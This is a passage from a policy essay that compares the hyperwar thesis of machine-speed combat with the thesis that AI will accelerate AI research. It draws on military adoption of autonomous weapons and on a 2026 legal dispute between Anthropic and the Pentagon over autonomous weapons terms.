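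If this theory explains why defense scholars doubt predictions about AGI, they should be just as cautious about hyperwar. Horowitz is fairly consistent. He doubts that AGI would quickly strengthen an army, and he told Schneider that he does not worry much about a rogue American drone swarm, partly because militaries are cautious.

Applied evenly, the theory counts more against hyperwar than against the research loop. Drones and software are cheap, but letting them make most of the decisions in combat would upset nearly everything about how an army trains and commands. One would therefore expect many armies to buy autonomous weapons and few to use all the autonomy they had bought. The evidence mostly fits:

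- The United States pioneered the defenses that protect armored vehicles from missiles, but by 2017 it had never fielded one, according to SIPRI. It worried about their very short reaction times, about countermeasures and about hurting nearby troops and civilians.
- The South Korean company DODAAM designed a gun turret, the Super aEgis II, to find, warn and shoot people by itself. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. By 2017, the company said, every user had set the turret to require a person's approval before it fired.
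- Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still decides whether to attack.
- Anti-drone weapons are among those for which the Pentagon most readily allows automation. Even so, Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the approvals for buying and fielding them as "historically lengthy".

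War can shorten these delays. Israel used its Trophy system to protect tanks in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armored vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 Russia deployed a drone that can find and attack targets without an operator. A long war between major powers would probably push both sides to automate much faster than in peacetime.

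Hyperwar in its full form also requires both sides to automate. Suppose each of two rivals has a 50% chance of handing most combat decisions to machines within ten years. If they decide independently, the chance that both do so is 25%. If each always copies the other, the chance rises to 50%, but it can never exceed the chance that the less likely adopter automates. If only one side automated, it might win quickly, as the tactical-speed thesis predicts, but its opponent would still make decisions at human speed.

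The research loop needs only a few companies to adopt AI, and they already use their own products. Adoption-capacity theory therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI research will accelerate, but good reason to doubt that armies will benefit soon. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, an army that takes three years to approve a system uses software 10 doublings behind the best. If faster research halved the doubling time, the same army would be 20 doublings behind.

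### What a ministry can buy

A defense ministry can order a faster kill chain, but it does not run the laboratories where AI research might accelerate. If this is why the two claims are received differently, one would expect officials to mostly ignore the possibility of AI speeding up AI research, rather than argue that it won't happen, and to treat AI companies as suppliers.

That is roughly how they behave. Hegseth's strategy orders new models into use within 30 days of release but does not consider whether releases might speed up. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026 speeds up military adoption and forbids companies to disable models that the armed forces have deployed. Both policies address the concerns of a customer. Most practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's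 survey expected AGI-like systems by 2032, so officials' silence does not show that they doubt progress will be rapid.

A ministry has to estimate what weapons its rivals will have in ten years, which depends partly on how fast AI improves. Its remit is therefore a poor excuse for ignoring the possibility that AI research will accelerate, and it is not evidence against that possibility.

### Money and threats

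Critics of hyperwar often point out who profits from it. If money explained the difference in reception, people with something to sell would promote the tactical-speed thesis, and the research-speed thesis would lack comparable backers.

Allen and Husain had a stake in an AI company when they wrote about hyperwar, and Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Lindsay made much the same complaint about people who predict AGI. Anthropic later announced in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for accelerating research, though companies can be sued over misleading claims in such filings.

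Financial incentives can also discourage people from endorsing either claim. A military service built around pilots and ships' crews may lose budgets and careers to machines, and an AI company that warns of runaway progress invites regulation. Incentives explain why both claims have enthusiastic promoters, but not why governments act more on one than the other. This explanation is most useful for finding people who speak against their own interest. One example is the turret buyers, who had already shown that they wanted the weapon but asked for less autonomy than the manufacturer offered.

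### The enemy's part

Both claims can lead to a race in which each side automates because it expects the other to. Hegseth's strategy calls military AI a race, yet it focuses less on AI research than on combat, so something other than belief in a race must explain why the two claims are received differently.

Competition affects the two cases differently. A ship's crew that does not respond before an enemy missile arrives may lose the ship, whereas a laboratory that falls behind can try again next month. An intelligence explosion also does not require a rival, although competition might bring a company more money and make it less patient.

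An enemy who adapts also makes machine speed harder to use, which is why the Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries". The problems in AI research may be very hard, but nobody changes them to defeat the software. Pressure from an enemy explains well why armies want to decide faster, but it is no reason to expect them to succeed sooner than laboratories.

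### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic seems to reverse the pattern. It expects AI to accelerate research dramatically, yet it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models for fully autonomous weapons.

The armed forces had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to an April 2026 court order reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the dispute began when Anthropic asked how the Pentagon had been using the model. Officials feared that the company might object to some uses, and asked it and other AI companies to permit use for "all lawful purposes".

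In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow the company's AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI was not reliable enough to control them. He had offered to help improve its reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He did not discuss whether combat would become too fast for people.

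The Pentagon's spokesman said that the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to build any, and he called the quarrel needless. He also considers large language models unready for such weapons. The two sides were arguing mainly about who should set the limits. Who sets them matters because the Pentagon's own rules do not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and the June memorandum orders the Pentagon to revise those rules.

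The early dates in the table come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Amodei and sets a deadline of February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 and March 3 | Trump and Hegseth declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
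| March 6 | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 26 | A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, rules for Anthropic |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation |
| Late August | Lin rules against the government again |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

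The two courts disagreed sharply. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record of the government's evidence "slim". Judge Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same court had weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

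The rulings cover partly different orders. The appeals court reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law, while Lin's case also concerned orders that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products and that defense contractors stop doing any business with the company. The exclusion remains lawful unless the full court changes the September ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

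The consequences of mistakes explain Anthropic's position better than any general belief about machine speed. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq were correct, and the military treated the result as a serious failure. A weapon's wrong shots can't be discarded afterward, whereas a laboratory can gain a great deal from a model that succeeds only half the time, if it can tell good results from bad ones. Ten independent attempts by such a model will all fail only about once in 1,000 times, and a program can often pick out the attempt that worked.

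If this explanation is right, people will hand decisions to machines first where mistakes do little harm or where waiting is worse than making a mistake. Coding fits the first condition and last-second missile defense fits the second. Campaign planning fits neither, since mistakes there can be disastrous and commanders usually have time to check. Choosing a research direction is harder to classify, because a bad choice doesn't cause deaths but can waste months before anyone notices.

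### Which explanations are good reasons

Explanations that appeal to a ministry's remit or a company's profits don't justify treating the theses differently, because neither bears on whether the theses are true. The race does bear on the tactical-speed thesis, which depends on rivals automating, but it doesn't make that thesis more likely than the other.

Precedent justifies more confidence that people are too slow for close missile defense than that AI research will keep accelerating, though METR's measurement has narrowed that gap. Precedent does not justify the same confidence that people are too slow for the rest of combat. It is also fair to ask for a different kind of evidence about research, because an intelligence explosion depends on whether research gains compound, and successful missile defenses don't show that.

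The consequences of mistakes and the difficulty of adoption are also good reasons to treat the two claims differently, but both mostly favor the research-speed thesis. Laboratories can use unreliable AI, discard its failures and adopt the next version within days, whereas armies have to trust a system before the battle, train people to use it and persuade commanders to give up control. An analyst who dismisses accelerating research because adoption is slow, but expects hyperwar within a few years, is applying the argument to the wrong thesis.
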